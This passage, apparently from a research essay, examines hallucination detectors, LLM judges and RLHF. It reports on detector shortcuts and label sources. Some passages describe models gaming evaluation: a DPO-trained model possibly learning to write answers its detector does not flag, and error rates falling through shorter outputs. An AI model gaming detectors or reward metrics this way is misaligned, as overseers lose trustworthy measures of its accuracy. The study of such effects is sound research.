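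All these figures come from test data that resemble the training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested what happens otherwise. They prepared detectors on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked hallucinations, and then applied them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC for Llama 2 7B fell almost to chance:

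| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on internal states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on internal states | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Even the scores in the middle column depend heavily on a shortcut. RAGTruth contains three tasks, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its answers when turning structured data into prose, but in only about half when answering questions or summarising. Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that labels every answer to the data task a hallucination and every other answer correct. Although the rule uses only the type of task, it scored 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, then the leading method.

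The positive theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes no link between one falsehood and another. A practical detector has to infer what unlabelled errors look like, and if it has learned to recognise a task, its labels are of little use for detecting errors on other tasks.

Fonseca and colleagues report better transfer. They trained their detector, InnerExpert, on questions about news from 2024 and 2025, then tested it on questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other datasets, including SQuAD. Its average AUROC was 0.91 for one model and 0.88 for another.

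Part of this may also come from the detector picking up whether the prompt contained a news passage. Each model answered the training questions twice, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. Gemma 4, one of the two models, hallucinated in 13 per cent of its answers with the passage and 85 per cent without it. At those rates, a rule that flags every answer written without the passage would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on the training answers. The test sets are split into the same two halves, and a model's internal states could easily reveal which half an answer belongs to. Testing the detector separately on each half would show how well it detects hallucinations without that shortcut.

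### Whether the labels have to come from people

The proof of the positive theorem requires correct labels, but they can come from any source. Karbasi and colleagues cite two works to show the practical value of negative examples. One is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, which learns from a program that checks formal proofs, not from human raters.

Outside mathematics, the obvious substitute for a human labeler is another language model acting as a judge. A good argument for human labels is that a judge is itself a hallucination detector, so the impossibility theorem would also apply to it if it had learned only from true statements. Using one to produce labels might only move the problem to the judge.

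This objection doesn't apply when the judge has a reliable document to compare the answer with. The judge then only has to check whether the answer agrees with the document, and doesn't need a general way to tell which statements are true. If the document gives one figure and the answer gives another, the judge can tell that the answer's figure is wrong.

The labels for InnerExpert came from such a judge. Fonseca and colleagues gave GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, each question with its news passage and the answer to assess, and it labelled more than 9,000 answers. One person then labelled 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts:

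| | Judge: supported | Judge: hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person: supported | 93 | 20 |
| Person: hallucinated | 7 | 80 |

The judge and the person agreed on 173 of the 200 answers, or 86.5 per cent. A method that measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the passage agreed with the person on 119. The sample was deliberately hard, since the judge and the wording measure disagreed on half of it, so agreement on ordinary answers may well be higher.

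The judge's errors were mostly false alarms. If its error rates on this sample held generally, it would flag 18 per cent of the answers from a model that never hallucinated. In one example from Fonseca and colleagues, the question was who won a prize for best director, and the passage identified the winner only as the director of *Barbie*. Gemma 4 correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge marked the answer as hallucinated, presumably because the passage doesn't contain her name. Checking answers against a document can therefore reject true statements that the document doesn't support.

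Other work obtains labels in similar ways. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on long answers whose names and other factual details can be checked against outside sources. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with reference answers. So even the supervised detectors in that comparison learned from a model's labels, and their scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini. This could favour them slightly over detectors that weren't trained on those labels.

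Judges do worse without documents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 errors in financial analyses by changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Five models looked for suspicious figures without access to the company filings. Llama 3 70B caught 51 per cent of the errors, GPT-4o caught 72 per cent, and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87 per cent. A simple program that compared the numbers with reference data caught 92 per cent.

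The models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a changed percentage often looks absurd while a cost that is 13 per cent too high looks normal. More recent models may do better, but any judge has little evidence that a plausible figure is wrong unless it already has the correct one.

Labels are also more reliable on simple claims close to their source than on polished reports. Singh and Pawar passed the analyses through a chain of models that computed ratios from the figures, turned them into prose and reviewed the result. By the end, GPT-4o caught only 51 per cent of the planted errors, and the comparison with reference data caught 67 per cent.

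The third premise is false as it stands, since documents and programs can also supply labels. Karbasi and colleagues could fairly answer that most of these sources depend on people. Someone wrote the news passages and the company filings, and a human annotator had to check the judge. But this makes people necessary as authors and auditors, whereas in RLHF they rate or compare a model's outputs.

### What raters' choices reveal

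Human feedback easily satisfies the positive theorem in one respect, because a single justified complaint from a user is enough for the detector of Karbasi and colleagues to reach a final verdict that the model hallucinates. But every language model in use would probably receive the same verdict, so it would be uninformative. People want to know which of a model's future answers are false, and feedback on earlier answers helps only as far as a detector can generalise from it.

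Preferences also carry less information than labels. As explained earlier, a ranking of answers doesn't show where the true ones end. The formula at the start of this section has the same limitation because it uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A reward model can therefore fit the raters' choices perfectly and still score false answers to one question above true answers to another, in which case no single cutoff score separates true answers from false ones across all prompts.

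Preferences may also have little to do with truth. A rater who can't check either answer has to judge by other qualities, such as clarity, tone or apparent confidence, and a fluent made-up answer may do better on these than an honest "I'm not sure".

Experts make mistakes too. The lawyers in the court cases above could have looked up every citation, but they still filed invented ones. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that the documented cases include orders written by judges. Raters who assess hundreds of answers a day are unlikely to be more careful. In theory, even the possibility of one wrong label can make exact detection impossible, as an earlier section showed.

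Karbasi and colleagues can reply that they mention RLHF only as one example of feedback that includes negative examples, and that they explicitly leave noisy labels and other forms of feedback for future work. A reward model could also learn a good deal about truth from enough comparisons, provided that raters check the facts and prefer true answers. This is a reasonable defence of RLHF, but it depends on how raters behave, which the theorems don't address.

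### What feedback does to the model

Another gap is that the theorems are about detecting hallucinations in a fixed model, while RLHF changes the model.

Training a model on labelled falsehoods can make the detector that relies on those labels fail. Suppose a model can produce infinitely many false sums. Raters label them one at a time, and after each label developers train the model to stop producing that sum. The detector checks whether the current model produces any labelled falsehood, finds none, and always answers "no hallucination". This answer is always wrong, because the model can still produce infinitely many other false sums. Real training also affects answers that nobody has rated, for better or worse, but the labels used in training are no longer good evidence about the new model. Assessing that model requires fresh labels on its outputs.

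The theory doesn't imply that a model needs examples labelled false to stop hallucinating, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator avoids hallucination without them. The best reply for Karbasi and colleagues is that such a generator may cover only a small part of the truth, while users expect an assistant to answer almost anything. They cite results on breadth, which show that examples labelled false allow a generator to cover the whole truth. This is a better theoretical argument for negative feedback in training than the detection theorems provide, but it still assumes correct labels on every statement in the domain.

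So experiments are needed to determine how much training on human feedback improves accuracy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits RLHF with significant gains in truthfulness as well as helpfulness. More recent results are mixed and depend heavily on what the training rewards.

The most favourable result comes from training on preference pairs in which the preferred answer is true and the rejected one is false. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes DPO training of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 21,000 such pairs from HaluEval. On 4,500 held-out prompts, the share of hallucinated responses fell from 85.5 to 37.7 per cent. However, these responses were classified by the DeBERTa detector described above, which was trained on the same HaluEval data. The study acknowledges that the model may partly have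 learned to write answers that this detector does not flag.

*PretrainRL* (2026) applies DPO during pre-training, with known facts as the preferred answers and false answers sampled from the model as the rejected ones. This comes close to what the positive theorem requires, because the negative labels are attached to statements the model produces. The method needs no human rater, but it works only for questions to which developers already have the answers.

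Training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, is a different kind of feedback. The labels are almost always right, yet factual accuracy elsewhere can get worse. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models trained to reason at length with counterparts that had no such training:

| Without large-scale reasoning training | With it | How the second model learned to reason |
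| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (14B, 7B and 1.5B) | R1-Distill-Qwen (same sizes) | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 |

The models with reasoning training hallucinated much more on three benchmarks, TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. These comparisons are between finished models that may differ in other ways, and several of the models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning can't explain the whole result. The paper's proposed remedy is also reinforcement learning, but with factual accuracy as part of the reward.

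One possible cause is that such rewards encourage guessing, to which Kalai and colleagues attribute much hallucination. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Even if all the labels are correct under both rules, only the second makes "I don't know" the better answer when the model is likely to be wrong.

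Measured accuracy can also improve without any gain in knowledge. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that factual error rates fell during training largely because the model's outputs became shorter and contained fewer claims. If 5 per cent of a model's claims are false, independently of one another, an answer with 20 claims has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one falsehood, while an answer with 5 claims has a 23 per cent chance, even though the model is no more accurate per claim. In the terms of the detection game, the model hallucinates less because its output set has shrunk.

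According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI used human feedback to train these models but changed much else between generations, so the comparison can't show what the rate would have been without feedback. It shows only that feedback has not reliably removed this error.

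Karbasi and colleagues could accept all these results. Their theorems don't address how well a particular training method works, and bad results from noisy preferences or badly chosen rewards don't show that accurate negative labels are useless. But the theorems also can't explain RLHF's successes, because those depend on how the model generalises from a finite amount of feedback, which the theorems don't cover.

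### The strongest version of the argument

The results still support using errors that have been checked. If the collection of possible worlds is not identifiable, no detector, however capable, can work from an arbitrary stream of true statements alone. It needs other evidence about the statements the model might get wrong. A correct label on a falsehood the model actually produces is the most direct evidence of this kind, and it requires no assumptions about which worlds are possible.

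The results support a particular kind of human feedback. Raters should have access to sources and mark individual claims as true or false, instead of choosing the answer they like better. They should rate random samples of the current model's output and get new samples after each round of training. Choosing between two answers serves the same purpose only when the rater has checked that one is true and the other false.

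When a document or proof checker can show whether an answer is correct, it can replace the human rater, and people need only audit the results. The case for human experts is strongest when no available document or program can do this, especially if the model and any model that might judge it have learned the same mistake from the same text.
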